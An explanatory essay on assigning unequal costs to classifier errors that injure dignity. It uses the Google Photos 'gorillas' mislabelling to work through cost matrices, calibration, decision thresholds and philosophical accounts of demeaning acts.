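# Specifying unequal costs for errors that carry dignitary harm

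## How a classifier comes to treat all mistakes as equal

A classifier is a computer program that gives each input, such as a photograph, a label from a fixed list. Designers usually build one by machine learning, which means feeding the program many labelled examples and adjusting it until its own labels mostly match. In cost-sensitive classification, the designer also states how bad each kind of mistake is. The usual examples involve money or health. Errors that carry dignitary harm are a harder case. Dignitary harm is an injury to a person's standing as someone owed respect, whether or not that person loses money, health or opportunity.

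### The Google Photos incident

In May 2015 Google released its Photos app, which automatically sorted users' pictures by what they showed. On 28 June Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, found that the app had correctly categorised his brother's graduation but had labelled a series of pictures of him and a friend at a concert, both of them Black, as "gorillas". In WBEZ's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), Alciné explained that people have long used the word against Black people, and he linked the comparison with apes to the days of slavery. He complained on Twitter, and Google resolved the matter within 14 hours.

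The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* quotes Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, telling Alciné that the error was "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen". The company apologised and stopped using the label altogether, and the block was still in place when WIRED published *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* in 2018. The BBC also reported that the app had been tagging dogs as horses in May. A plain count of errors gives that mistake the same weight as tagging a person as a gorilla.

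In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) wrote that it was "almost certain" that Google's algorithm minimised a fixed measure of error that gave every mistake the same cost, so that mistaking a person for a gorilla counted no more than mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier. He distinguished two jobs that a trained network can do. In a purely perceptual job, it passes probabilities to another part of the system, for instance 70 percent for a Norfolk terrier and 30 percent for a Norwich terrier, and that part decides what to do. The designer can then simply aim for the most accurate probabilities. In a decision-making job, the network's output leads directly to an action. Posting a label where people will see it is an action with consequences, so the designer has to specify the cost of calling a thing of type A a thing of type B.

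This is an inference, and Russell wrote that it was unclear exactly how the error occurred. Google as a company never published the cause. Zunger asked Alciné for permission to examine the data in his account. In replies quoted in The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015), he said of image recognition in general that obscured faces can cause trouble and that different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing. He added that Google once had a problem with tagging people of all races as dogs, for similar reasons.

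Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology later gave a different explanation. They told The New York Times (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023) that Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few employees to try the feature before release. Alciné had suspected the same in 2015, when he asked what kind of images and people Google had used.

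The two explanations are compatible, because the training data affect how often the system confuses a person with something else, and the costs affect what it does when it is unsure. Zunger's longer-term fixes addressed both, and included better recognition of dark-skinned faces and a list of "words to be careful about in photos of people". The list is a rough form of unequal cost, since it singles out certain labels as worse to get wrong.

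### Probability, loss and error rate

A classifier might have three labels: person, gorilla and dog. For each photo, the network computes a raw score per label, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into predicted probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. In the simplest design, the system then posts the label with the highest probability.

Training needs a loss function, a quantity that the learning algorithm tries to make small. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026), in *When Labels Have Structure*, call the default in virtually every image classification pipeline. For one photo it is

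$$L = -\sum_i p(i)\,\log q(i)$$

where *q(i)* is the predicted probability of label *i*, and *p(i)* is 1 for the correct label and 0 for all the others. Because of those zeros, every term but one drops out. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label: about 0.11 if the network gave that label 90 percent, 0.51 at 60 percent and 4.6 at 1 percent. The algorithm averages this over the whole training collection and nudges the network's internal numbers in whatever direction brings the average down.

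If the network labels a photo of a person as 60 percent person, 39 percent gorilla and 1 percent dog, the loss is 0.51. If dog gets 39 percent and gorilla 1 percent, the loss is still 0.51, because it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong labels. Chan and colleagues object that confusing a husky with a beagle is a smaller mistake than confusing it with a motorcycle, a difference that standard cross-entropy does not reflect.

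Even if Russell is right that Google's system gave every error the same cost, the training loss may not have been the part that needed changing. Over many examples, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so a network that has learned its probabilities well this way is well suited to the perceptual task. The equal costs cause harm at the next step, when the system posts the most likely label. That rule minimizes the number of mistakes, which is the right aim only if all mistakes are equally bad.

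The usual way of scoring a finished classifier also treats all mistakes as equal. The error rate is the share of test photos whose top label is wrong, and top-1 accuracy, which researchers report more often, is the share whose top label is right. A classifier that mislabels 300 of 10,000 photos has an error rate of 3 percent whether those photos show terriers or people.

The yearly contest built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images arranged in a hierarchy of concepts, at first took the severity of mistakes into account. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) reports that the organisers also computed a hierarchical error, which counted a wrong label from a distant branch more heavily than a near miss. It ranked the contestants in the same order as the simpler measures did, so from 2012 the organisers reported only whether the correct label was among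 a system's top five guesses. A neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto won easily that year, and later work reported results in the same way. But a measure that doesn't change the ranking can still show whether mistakes are becoming less severe. When *Making Better Mistakes* compared well-known networks from the following years, it found that the number of mistakes had fallen dramatically while their typical severity, measured by distance in the hierarchy, had hardly changed.

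Google's photo labelling descends from that contest. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013), a post on the 2013 forerunner of the Photos labeller, reports that Google built and trained models similar to the Toronto team's and launched the result in a little over six months. Google started with about 2,000 candidate labels and kept the 1,100 most precise. Precision is the share of photos given a label that deserve it, so this selection also relied on counting errors. Rosenberg judged which errors were tolerable by resemblance, and considered it "reasonable" to mistake a donkey for a dog but not a tree for a dog. That standard cannot pick out the gorilla error, whose gravity comes from the history of the word. Rosenberg does not mention unequal costs. It is not known whether the 2015 app used the same model, so the post makes Russell's inference more plausible but does not settle it.

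### Calibration

A classifier's predicted probabilities need to be calibrated if we are to apply costs to them. A classifier is calibrated when events it gives probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. For example, among all the photos it rates 70 percent likely to show a gorilla, about 70 in 100 do.

The expected calibration error is a common summary of calibration. As *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes it, the tester sorts the test photos into bins by the top label's probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. If the network is 90 percent confident on 1,000 photos and right on 850 of them, that bin has a gap of 0.05. The result depends somewhat on the number of bins.

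Averaging can hide a large gap in a small group, which matters for the dispute about training data. Suppose that 200 photos in a test set of 10,000 show dark-skinned people in poor light, and that the network is 90 percent confident on these but right only 40 percent of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy for this group is 0.5, but the group makes up only 2 percent of the photos, so it can add at most 0.01 to the overall figure. Rosenberg reported that the 2013 system generalised well to personal photos, although Google had trained it on web images that looked quite different. The system may have done well across the whole collection but still performed badly on photos of some people.

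### The cost matrix

A cost matrix is a table that gives, for each true class and each predicted class, how bad that outcome is. For the three-label classifier, treating all mistakes as equal amounts to this:

| True class | Predicted person | Predicted gorilla | Predicted dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gorilla | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Correct labels cost nothing and every mistake costs 1. Adding up the costs over a test set is then the same as counting the errors. A designer who regards one mistake as far graver than the rest can raise a single cell:

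| True class | Predicted person | Predicted gorilla | Predicted dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | **1,000** | 1 |
| Gorilla | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table is no longer symmetrical. The entry for labelling a gorilla as a person is still 1, because the animal suffers no insult. The 1,000 is only an illustration, and many people would dispute leaving the person-dog cell at 1.

Suppose the network gives a photo a 50 percent probability of showing a gorilla, 45 percent a person and 5 percent a dog. Under the first table, the best choice is to post "gorilla", the label most likely to be right. Under the second, posting "gorilla" carries a 45 percent chance of an error that costs 1,000, while posting "person" risks a cost of at most 1, so "person" is a much better choice. The best label changes only because the costs do, since the network and the photo are the same in both cases.

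The costs can do this only when the network's probabilities reflect uncertainty about the label. Suppose that, for lack of suitable training photos, the network assigns a photo of a person a probability of one in a million for "person" and nearly all the rest for "gorilla". A cost of 1,000 multiplied by a millionth is only a thousandth, so the system posts "gorilla" under either table. If the 2015 error was of this kind, a better cost matrix would not have prevented it, and the former employees' explanation matters more than Russell's. If the network gave "person" a higher probability, unequal costs might have been enough. The public record does not show which happened. More data would not have removed the need for costs, because some errors will remain. As the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio told Manoush Zomorodi on the podcast *Note to Self*, in an exchange that WBEZ reproduced,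 "you have to deal with the fact that there will be mistakes".

Similar cost matrices are in use elsewhere. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) describes one for medical images, in which confusing two conditions that look alike keeps a weight of 1, false alarms get their own weight, and missed critical diagnoses get a severe one. The first question to ask about any such table is where its numbers come from. In medicine, a designer can at least point to what happens to the patient. It is much less obvious what could justify the 1,000 above. A system with 1,100 labels also has 1,208,900 possible confusions, and Russell doubted that Google could have specified all the costs up front even if it had tried.

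Once someone has assigned a cost to each kind of mistake, the costs can be applied during training or afterwards. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* applies them during training, multiplying the cross-entropy on each image by the weight for the mistake the network is currently making. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) instead takes a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy and applies the cost matrix to its probabilities. In both applications studied in *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), training with unequal costs backfired, and it would have been better to train without them and adjust the predictions later.

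Testing may not reveal that the error costs are wrong or that nobody set them. Mislabeling people as gorillas in three of 10,000 test photos changes the error rate by 0.03 percentage points. An error that affects one photo in a million will probably not appear in a test of that size, but it will appear in a service with a very large number of users. Alciné, rather than Google, found the error in the Photos app. Google did catch a similar fault during internal testing of its Nest security camera, which mistook some Black people for animals, and a person familiar with the episode told The New York Times that the company fixed it before release.

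## Which errors injure dignity, and what that does to a cost matrix

Jacky Alciné did not lose money, a job or medical care because of the gorilla label. A designer who gives that error a cost of 1,000 must be counting some other injury. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have each described such an injury, and their descriptions differ in ways that affect which entries in the matrix should be high.

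### Injury without loss

Courts have long compensated people for insults that caused them no financial loss. In common-law countries, lawyers call these wrongs dignitary torts (a tort is a wrong for which one person can sue another) and the injury they cause dignitary harm. Battery, for instance, covers blows but also any intentional contact that offends a reasonable sense of personal dignity. In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel*, a 1967 Texas case, Emmit Fisher, a Black mathematician who worked for NASA, was queuing at a lunch buffet when the manager snatched the plate from his hand and shouted that the club would not serve a Black man. No one touched Fisher's body, and he did not claim to have feared injury. The Texas Supreme Court still restored the $400 that a jury had awarded him for humiliation and indignity, reasoning that snatching a plate from a man's hand is as offensive as touching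 him.

Battery requires intention, however, and nobody at Google meant to insult Alciné. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman offered an account that doesn't require intention, arguing that drawing distinctions among people is wrong when it demeans them. According to Kershnar's review, *Deborah Hellman, When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, she holds that people demean someone when they express that the person is less worthy of concern and respect and also have power over that person. Context and convention determine what an act expresses. Reinhardt (2024), in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, retells Hellman's main example, which comes from Nelson Mandela's autobiography. Prisons under apartheid gave Black prisoners shorts and gave white and Asian prisoners long trousers. In the British upper-class custom that the colonists brought, boys wore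 shorts and men did not, so the uniform marked Black men as children, even though shorts suited the climate and may have been more comfortable.

In a 2017 paper on machine learning, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew a related distinction. As Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, a system causes allocational harm when it unfairly deprives members of a social group of opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or housing. It causes representational harm when its output affects how people understand and regard a group, and so the group's standing in society. One of their examples is a search engine that returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls".

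Representational and dignitary harm overlap but are not the same. Katzman and colleagues hold that representational harm lowers a group's standing and thereby harms every member, whereas Fisher's injury was personal. An image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men lowers the standing of women without insulting any particular woman. The gorilla label did both kinds of harm because it insulted Alciné and his friend and repeated an old slander against Black people.

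### What an image tag can do

Katzman and colleagues identify four types of representational harm in image tagging, the task of attaching descriptive words to pictures. They class a fifth concern, denying people the ability to identify themselves, as a harm to individuals that can lead to the other four. An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022), counted all five as representational harms.

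Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) revised the list in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin introduced, separates the words of an utterance from the act a speaker performs with them and from the effects of that act. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question, the act is a request, and the effect may be that someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues apply this theory to language-generating systems, in which they include image taggers. They keep stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts and reclassify the other two items as consequences of such acts.

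| Type | Example in image tagging | Place in Corvi and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying: treating a social group as natural and fixed | A gender classifier assigns one of two labels from appearance alone | Consequence of stereotyping, demeaning or erasing |
| Stereotyping: applying an over-general belief about a group | "Nurse" on a photo of a female doctor | Act |
| Demeaning: suggesting that a group deserves less respect | "Gorilla" on a photo of Black people | Act |
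| Erasing: failing to recognise a group or what belongs to it | No "person" tag on a photo of someone wearing a hijab | Act |
| Denying self-identification: imposing a social category on someone | A gender tag that the person in the photo had no say in | Consequence of describing people as members of groups |

The revision helps a designer decide what can be assigned a cost. A designer can tell from a system's output whether it has likened a group to animals, which Corvi and colleagues list under demeaning, with dehumanisation as its consequence. Some later effects do not appear in the output. Their example is people taking less part in public life, which researchers would have to study by observing behaviour over time. A cost matrix can refer only to labels, so a designer has to estimate those effects and include them in the cost of the label that causes them.

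### Whether a program can demean anyone

No one at Google chose the label for Alciné's photos, and an image classifier has no attitude towards anybody, but for Hellman this makes no difference. Hellman (2005) argued in *It's Not the Thought That Counts* that a person's aims affect how much we should blame them, not whether they wrongfully discriminated. People can also sort others without meaning to. Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen because a player's sex or race may influence even a well-meaning director.

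In her later book, the meaning of an act is its best interpretation, given the speaker, the words and the context. Kershnar reports that she calls this modestly objective, meaning that the right interpretation is the one people would reach in ideal conditions for knowing. Everyone could therefore be mistaken about it, and the feelings of the affected group do not settle it. Reinhardt finds this well suited to algorithms. People may never learn how an opaque system has sorted them, and so may never feel demeaned. Algorithms also have no intentions, so a test that required intention would exempt all of them. Reinhardt adds that combinations of harmless-looking data can produce demeaning patterns that no developer wants.

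Hellman's condition about power is harder to apply, because it is unclear who holds power over whom when a phone app labels a photo. Google decides how its software describes millions of people's pictures, which may be enough to meet the condition. Reinhardt rejects the condition and argues that we can demean people over whom we have no power by failing to express the respect they are due. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on discrimination gives a supporting example from Sophia Moreau, in which a male student demeans a female classmate by excluding her from a study group because of her sex.

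The same entry raises an objection that applies closely to the classifier. In its example, a tourist who does not know the local conventions utters a slur. If the word hurts nobody and the tourist is not at fault, it is unclear why the word's conventional meaning should make uttering it wrong. If someone is hurt, or the tourist should have known better, the hurt or the carelessness explains the wrong and the meaning adds nothing to the explanation. Kershnar similarly argues that an act wrongs a person only if it infringes a claim of theirs, such as a claim over their body or property, or treats them unfairly, and that a demeaning act need not do either.

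One reply is that the meaning of an act depends on the attitude that observers can reasonably attribute to whoever is responsible for it, which on this reading is the company. Its engineers may have felt only goodwill, but a customer could still reasonably take the label as a sign that Google had not given much thought to Black users. Benjamin Eidelson's rival theory, which the encyclopedia also describes, supports the same conclusion. Eidelson argues that we disrespect people when we fail to give their interests proper weight in deciding what to do. This applies to the network's designers, since the network itself does not deliberate. If they gave the gorilla error the same cost as a confusion of terriers because they never thought to ask whether it was worse, the equal cost matrix is itself evidence of that failure. Unlike the tourist, they could not plead ignorance, because the history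 behind the gorilla comparison was well known in 2015.

DiFranco and Morgan, philosophers who write on slurs, also hold that a slur can be wrong even when it affects no one, such as when the speaker is alone. They think it is wrong because it expresses a morally defective attitude. Their account is harder to apply to a program than Hellman's, because a program has no attitude to express.

Some philosophers reject all of this and hold that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. In its narrowest form, this view counts only hurt that someone experiences. Corvi and colleagues discuss a taxonomy by Chien and Danks (2024) that comes close to this view, defining representational harms as negative effects on people's psychological states. The view may appeal to designers because researchers can ask people how much an error upset them. But a label that nobody sees would then have zero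 cost, and a demeaning label would have a lower cost if people had come to accept it. The encyclopedia tests harm-based views with the example of a man who fires a woman out of sexism but hides the reason perfectly, leaving her free to take a better-paid job. Many people judge that he still wronged her. Defenders can answer that a rule against discrimination prevents more harm if people follow it even in harmless cases. A designer could use the same reasoning to assign a high cost to a grave error whether or not anyone notices it.

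This is partly a dispute about what the number in the matrix measures. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) criticize writers on algorithms for conflating harms and wrongs. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, they distinguish the two and hold that only a wrong necessarily involves a moral judgement. A cost of 1,000 could represent the distress an error causes, the seriousness of the wrong, or a mixture of both, so two designers who agree on the number may disagree about what would justify changing it.

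### Whether a probability can wrong someone

The philosopher Rima Basu goes further than Hellman and argues that a belief can wrong a person even if the believer never acts on it. Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* begins with a conference dinner at which Jim mistakes a fellow philosopher for a waiter and asks him why his water is taking so long. Most philosophers at the dinner are white and his colleague is not, so "waiter" is the likelier guess on skin colour alone. Jim reasons much as a classifier does when it assigns the most probable label. Basu holds that he wrongs his colleague by what he believes as well as by what he says.

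Basu supports the claim with cases that rule out other explanations one at a time. A security guard, Jake, believes that a customer named Jada has stolen a purse, but he dislikes his employer and does nothing. Jada would still mind the belief. A racist hermit finds a photograph of a man called Sanjeev in some rubbish and concludes that Sanjeev smells of curry. The belief is true, because Sanjeev has just been cooking curry, and he will never hear of it. Basu's intuition is that the hermit has still failed to relate to Sanjeev as he should, just as a person whose partner secretly cheats is wronged without finding out. Basu's *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* centres on a "supposedly rational racist", whose evidence may favour racist conclusions because racism has shaped the world that produced it. A well-calibrated classifier trained on data from the same world would be in a similar position.

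Marušić and White (2018), in *How can beliefs wrong*, connect two difficulties for this view. A moral duty to believe something seems to be the wrong kind of reason for a belief, because it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. But if people may believe whatever the evidence supports, morality becomes redundant, since the evidence has already settled the question. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* offers a different diagnosis, on which Jim may have wronged his colleague by not giving him the open mind or closer look he was owed, but the belief itself wronged nobody.

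Basu's argument probably doesn't extend to classifiers, because she describes a failure in how one person relates to another, and a network doesn't seem to have that kind of relationship with the people in its photos. If the argument did extend, a network that gave a photo of a man a 39 percent probability of showing a gorilla would wrong him at that moment, even if the system then posted "person". This would undermine the whole approach of attaching costs to labels, since no cost on posted labels could prevent that wrong. Her critics' diagnosis applies more readily to classifiers because it places the wrong in the gathering of evidence, where the two former Google employees also placed the fault.

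### What the cost depends on

A designer who accepts some version of the claim that a machine's error can injure dignity must next specify the cost of that error. A cost matrix defined over labels can represent only part of what matters.

A cost matrix can represent harm that comes from pairing a label with an image. Katzman and colleagues observe that neither the tag "gorillas" nor the photo of Alciné and his friend would have been objectionable alone. The matrix handles this by raising the cost in one cell, the one for people tagged as gorillas. Google instead blocked the label everywhere, treating the harm as a property of the word, and so lost the correct gorilla tags as well.

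But the usual cost matrix also puts zeros along the diagonal, which assumes that a correct label harms no one. Katzman and colleagues give several counterexamples. Some taggers tend to describe men by profession and women by appearance, which perpetuates a stereotype even if every tag is accurate. A system can also demean Black women by correctly tagging white women as "women" while leaving the tag off Black women. Other cases fit no row of the matrix, because each row presupposes a true class that the label can be checked against. Katzman and colleagues argue that a classifier that infers gender from faces cannot be perfectly accurate, because appearance does not determine a person's gender.

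A more serious difficulty is that the cost depends on who is in the picture. Consider the label "ape" on photographs of three subjects, with costs chosen only for illustration:

| Subject of the photo | True label | Cost of "ape" |
|---|---|---|
| A Black man | Person | 1,000 |
| A white man | Person | 20 |
| A marble athlete | Statue | 1 |

The white man may well be annoyed, since "ape" is an insult to anyone, but the label does not place him in a group that others have long called subhuman. The statue has a row of its own. The two men share one, so a matrix over labels has to give them the same cost. If a tenth of the men in the photos are Black, the average is

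$$0.1 \times 1{,}000 + 0.9 \times 20 = 118$$

which is less than an eighth of the right figure for the Black man and almost six times the right figure for the white man. Even the statue's row is too coarse. Calling a marble athlete an ape is an ordinary error, but calling a statue of Martin Luther King an ape would insult the man it portrays and other Black people with him.

The obvious repair is to split the row for "person" by social group. In a system with 1,100 labels, replacing one row with ten adds 9,891 possible confusions, an increase of less than 1 percent. The main obstacle is that the system must then estimate the race of everyone in a photo before it can look up the cost. This sorts people into racial categories by appearance, which is what Katzman and colleagues mean by reifying a group, and denies those people any say in the matter. Both are harms on the list, and the designer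 would be committing them to reduce a third.

The designer can avoid this problem for the ape label by applying the cost of 1,000 to every person, regardless of race. The system will then post "ape" only when a person is unlikely to be in the picture. It will miss some real apes, but those omissions insult nobody. This approach works less well for a label that correctly describes some people. Suppose a tagging system made Jim's mistake and labeled a guest as a waiter. The error is worse when the guest is Black than when the guest is white, because people have long assumed that Black people are there to serve. If the designer applies the higher cost to everyone, the system will fail to tag many actual waiters. Applying it only to Black people will make the system miss a larger share of Black waiters than of white ones.

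The second option also conflicts with a proposed test of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Babic and Johnson King argue that fairness requires equal care for each group. They compare the ratio of false positives (here, guests tagged as waiters) to false negatives (waiters the system fails to tag), and they treat a difference in that ratio between groups as prima facie evidence of unfairness. If costs varied by race, the ratio would differ because the designer took care to avoid an insult that falls mainly on one group. An auditor who saw only the ratio could not distinguish that care from neglect. A designer who uses such costs will therefore have to explain them, although the conflict does not show that they are unfair.

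History and audience affect the cost too. In Hellman's theory, shorts that demean prisoners in one country carry no such meaning on a beach. Victorian cartoonists often drew Irish people as apes, so the low cost assigned to the white man would have been wrong for an Irishman in London in the 1880s. Katzman and colleagues mention the tag "costume" on a photo of a religious group's wedding clothes. The tag trivialises the tradition, although it would be accurate for the same kind of garment in a theatre's wardrobe. A matrix is therefore specific to a place and a period, and somebody has to revise it as meanings change.

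Wang and colleagues point out that the people who see a label are not always the people in the photo. The label "ape" on a photo of a Black man could sit unread in a search index, or appear on his own phone or in an album he shares with his employer. If only experienced hurt matters, the cost is zero in the first case and probably highest in the last. Hellman would say the label can demean him even if he never sees it. The purpose of the service also changes which errors are worst. Katzman and colleagues suggest that a social media company might remove tags that risk demeaning people, while developers of a tool that describes pictures to blind users might consider it worse to leave people out. The two products would need different cost matrices even if they ran the same network.

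### When errors accumulate

Every cost matrix assumes that the cost of an error does not depend on which other errors the system has made. Ten errors that cost 1,000 each total 10,000, whoever they affect. This assumption may be false for dignitary harm. If a photo tagger labels ten men of ten different backgrounds as apes, people will probably conclude that it is bad at recognising men. If all ten men are Black, people have reason to see a pattern, and the pattern is an additional insult.

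To express this, a designer would have to count the grave errors against each group *g*, written *n(g)*, and apply a function *h* that rises faster than the count:

$$\text{total cost} = \sum_g h(n(g))$$

With *h(n) = n²*, for example, ten errors spread evenly over ten groups cost 10 in total, while ten against one group cost 100. An eleventh error against that same group adds 21, but a first error against a new group adds only 1. A fixed matrix entry cannot represent both costs, so the system would need a record of its past errors against each group to calculate the cost of the next label.

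The encyclopedia's entry on discrimination attributes to Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen the similar view that discrimination does much of its harm cumulatively, through many acts that each add a little to a group's disadvantage. The standard objection is that each person then contributes too little to be held responsible. That objection is weaker when a single program labels photos for millions of people, because one company is responsible for all the labels. Some of the harms in Katzman and colleagues' taxonomy exist only across many labels. For example, a tagger can apply "beautiful" to one racial group less often than to others without any single missing tag being a mistake.

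Corvi and colleagues' scheme fits fixed costs better. They hold that a demeaning output entrenches a harmful social hierarchy at the moment the system produces it, and they analyse particular outputs, not rates or distributions. The two approaches can both be right about different harms. The curve may also bend the other way for the gorilla error, with the first case causing most of the harm: Alciné's complaint alone led Google to abandon the label for years. These are arguments about the shape of *h*, not measurements of it. A designer who suspects that repetition makes matters worse can set a separate limit on how often the system may make a grave error against any one group. Checking that limit requires knowing each person's group, but the designer can use a test collection whose subjects have described themselves, without building a race classifier into the product.

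## How costs turn probabilities into a decision

A designer who has settled on a cost matrix, with whatever compromises, can apply it to a network that already exists. For each label it could post, the system multiplies the cost of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. This sum is the label's expected cost, and the system posts the label whose expected cost is lowest. In symbols, it chooses the label *j* that minimises

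$$\sum_i p(i)\,C(i,j)$$

Here *p(i)* is the probability that the network assigns to true class *i* (the loss formula earlier called it *q(i)*), and *C(i,j)* is the cost of posting label *j* on a photo whose true class is *i*. Charles Elkan pointed out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that under this rule it can be best to act as if one class is true even when another is more probable. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one.

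### The three-label example

For the earlier photo, the network gives probabilities of 50 percent for gorilla, 45 percent for person and 5 percent for dog. For a second, clearer photo, it gives 96 percent for gorilla, 1 percent for person and 3 percent for dog. The table shows the expected cost of each label when every mistake costs 1, and again when calling a person a gorilla costs 1,000 instead. The lowest figure in each column is in bold.

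| Label posted | Unclear photo, equal costs | Unclear photo, unequal costs | Clearer photo, equal costs | Clearer photo, unequal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.55 | **0.55** | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gorilla | **0.50** | 450.05 | **0.04** | 10.03 |
| Dog | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | **0.97** |

The unclear photo's label changes as before. The expected cost of 450.05 is 0.45 × 1,000 for the chance of insulting someone, plus 0.05 × 1 for the chance that the animal is a dog.

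For the clearer photo, the system oddly posts "dog", even though it gives that label a 97 percent chance of being wrong. "Gorilla" is too risky, and "dog" is slightly more probable than "person", the only other label. The choice also depends on the matrix assigning a cost of only 1 to calling a person a dog. If that cost were above 3, the system would post "person" instead. Raising the cost in one cell therefore makes the neighbouring cells matter more, including those the designer never thought about. The system also cannot post nothing, an option that would have its own cost.

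The label with the lowest expected cost can be an improbable one. Lin (2021), in *Cost-sensitive Classification*, gives a cost matrix for diagnosing patients with bird flu, a cold or nothing. Calling a bird flu patient healthy costs 100,000, diagnosing that patient with a cold costs 1,000, and calling a cold patient healthy costs 3,000. Diagnosing a healthy person with a cold costs 30, and with bird flu 100. Suppose a patient is 95 percent likely to be healthy, 4 percent to have a cold and 1 percent to have bird flu. The expected cost is 1,120 for "healthy" and 38.5 for "cold", so "cold" is the better diagnosis even though it is probably wrong.

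### The threshold

With only two labels, the rule reduces to a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a photo shows a gorilla, and 1 − *p* the probability that it shows a person. Missing a gorilla costs 1 and calling a person a gorilla costs *R*. Posting "gorilla" then has an expected cost of *R*(1 − *p*), and posting "person" has an expected cost of *p*. "Gorilla" is the better label when

$$R(1-p) < p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{R}{R+1}$$

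*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. When the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a false positive costs *R* times as much as a false negative, the threshold rises to about 0.91 for *R* = 10, 0.999 for *R* = 1,000 and 0.999999 for *R* = 1,000,000. In medicine the false negative is usually the worse mistake, so doctors want a low threshold. The gorilla label needs a high one because a false positive insults the person labelled.

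Among photos exactly at the threshold, there are *R* gorillas for every person. A designer who sets *R* at 1,000 is willing to lose up to 1,000 correct gorilla labels to prevent one grave error.

With more than two labels, a fixed cutoff of 0.999 would be too strict. If every other mistake costs 1, "gorilla" has a lower expected cost than "person" whenever the network's probability for gorilla is more than *R* times its probability for person. Suppose a photo gets 70 percent for gorilla, 29.99 percent for chimpanzee and 0.01 percent for person. The ratio of gorilla to person is 7,000 to 1, so the system can post "gorilla" at *R* = 1,000 even though chimpanzee remains a real possibility. It can't do so for the clearer photo in the table, where the ratio is only 96 to 1.

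### Which matrices are coherent

Elkan's basic condition for two classes is that a wrong label must cost more than the right one, whichever class is true. If only one class meets this condition, the best policy is to give every photo the same label. Elkan's related test for larger matrices is that a label is never worth posting if another label costs no more for every true class.

The gorilla label passes this test at any finite *R* because posting "gorilla" costs less than posting "person" when the photo shows a gorilla. The label therefore stays in use for sufficiently clear photos. Google's block makes sense under a different matrix, in which missing a gorilla costs nothing. "Person" then never costs more than "gorilla", and even a small *R* rules the gorilla label out. An infinite *R* would have the same effect, although people dispute whether an insult can have an infinite cost.

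Elkan also requires the designer to measure all costs from the same starting point. The matrix that came with a published dataset of German loan applicants breaks this requirement. It assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, which is an actual loss, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, which is a missed profit, and 0 to a correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's money unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the cost should be the same in both cases.

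To show the contradiction, Elkan imagines one applicant of each of the four kinds. The bank gains 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so it ends up 4 poorer. If it instead makes four good loans, it ends up 4 richer. The two outcomes differ by 8, but their total costs under the matrix are 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

The faulty matrix still leads to the right lending decisions. Subtracting 1 from both entries for good customers gives a coherent matrix, in which refusals cost 0, a bad loan costs 5 and a good loan costs −1. With either matrix, the bank should lend when the chance of repayment is above five in six. The fault matters only when someone adds up the costs to judge the bank's performance.

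Several other changes to a matrix also leave every decision as it was:

| Change to the matrix | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|
| Multiply every entry by the same positive number | None: every expected cost grows in proportion |
| Add the same number to every entry | None: every expected cost rises equally |
| Add the same number to every entry for one true class | None: every label is equally affected |
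| Add the same number to every entry for one label | Can change them: the system uses that label less |
| Multiply every entry for one true class | Can change them: this acts like making the class more probable |

The first two rows come from Elkan and the third from Ling and Sheng, who also note that doubling the frequency of a class has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing it. Elkan concludes that with two classes, only one number affects the decision. The 1,000 is therefore how many times worse a grave error is than an ordinary one, not an absolute quantity of harm.

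Inconsistent starting points affect decisions when they occur within a single true class. Suppose a designer sets the cost of labeling a photo of a person "gorilla" relative to a correct label, but sets the cost of labeling the same photo "dog" relative to no label. The two costs then measure different things, and the system may choose the wrong label.

### What extreme costs demand of the probabilities

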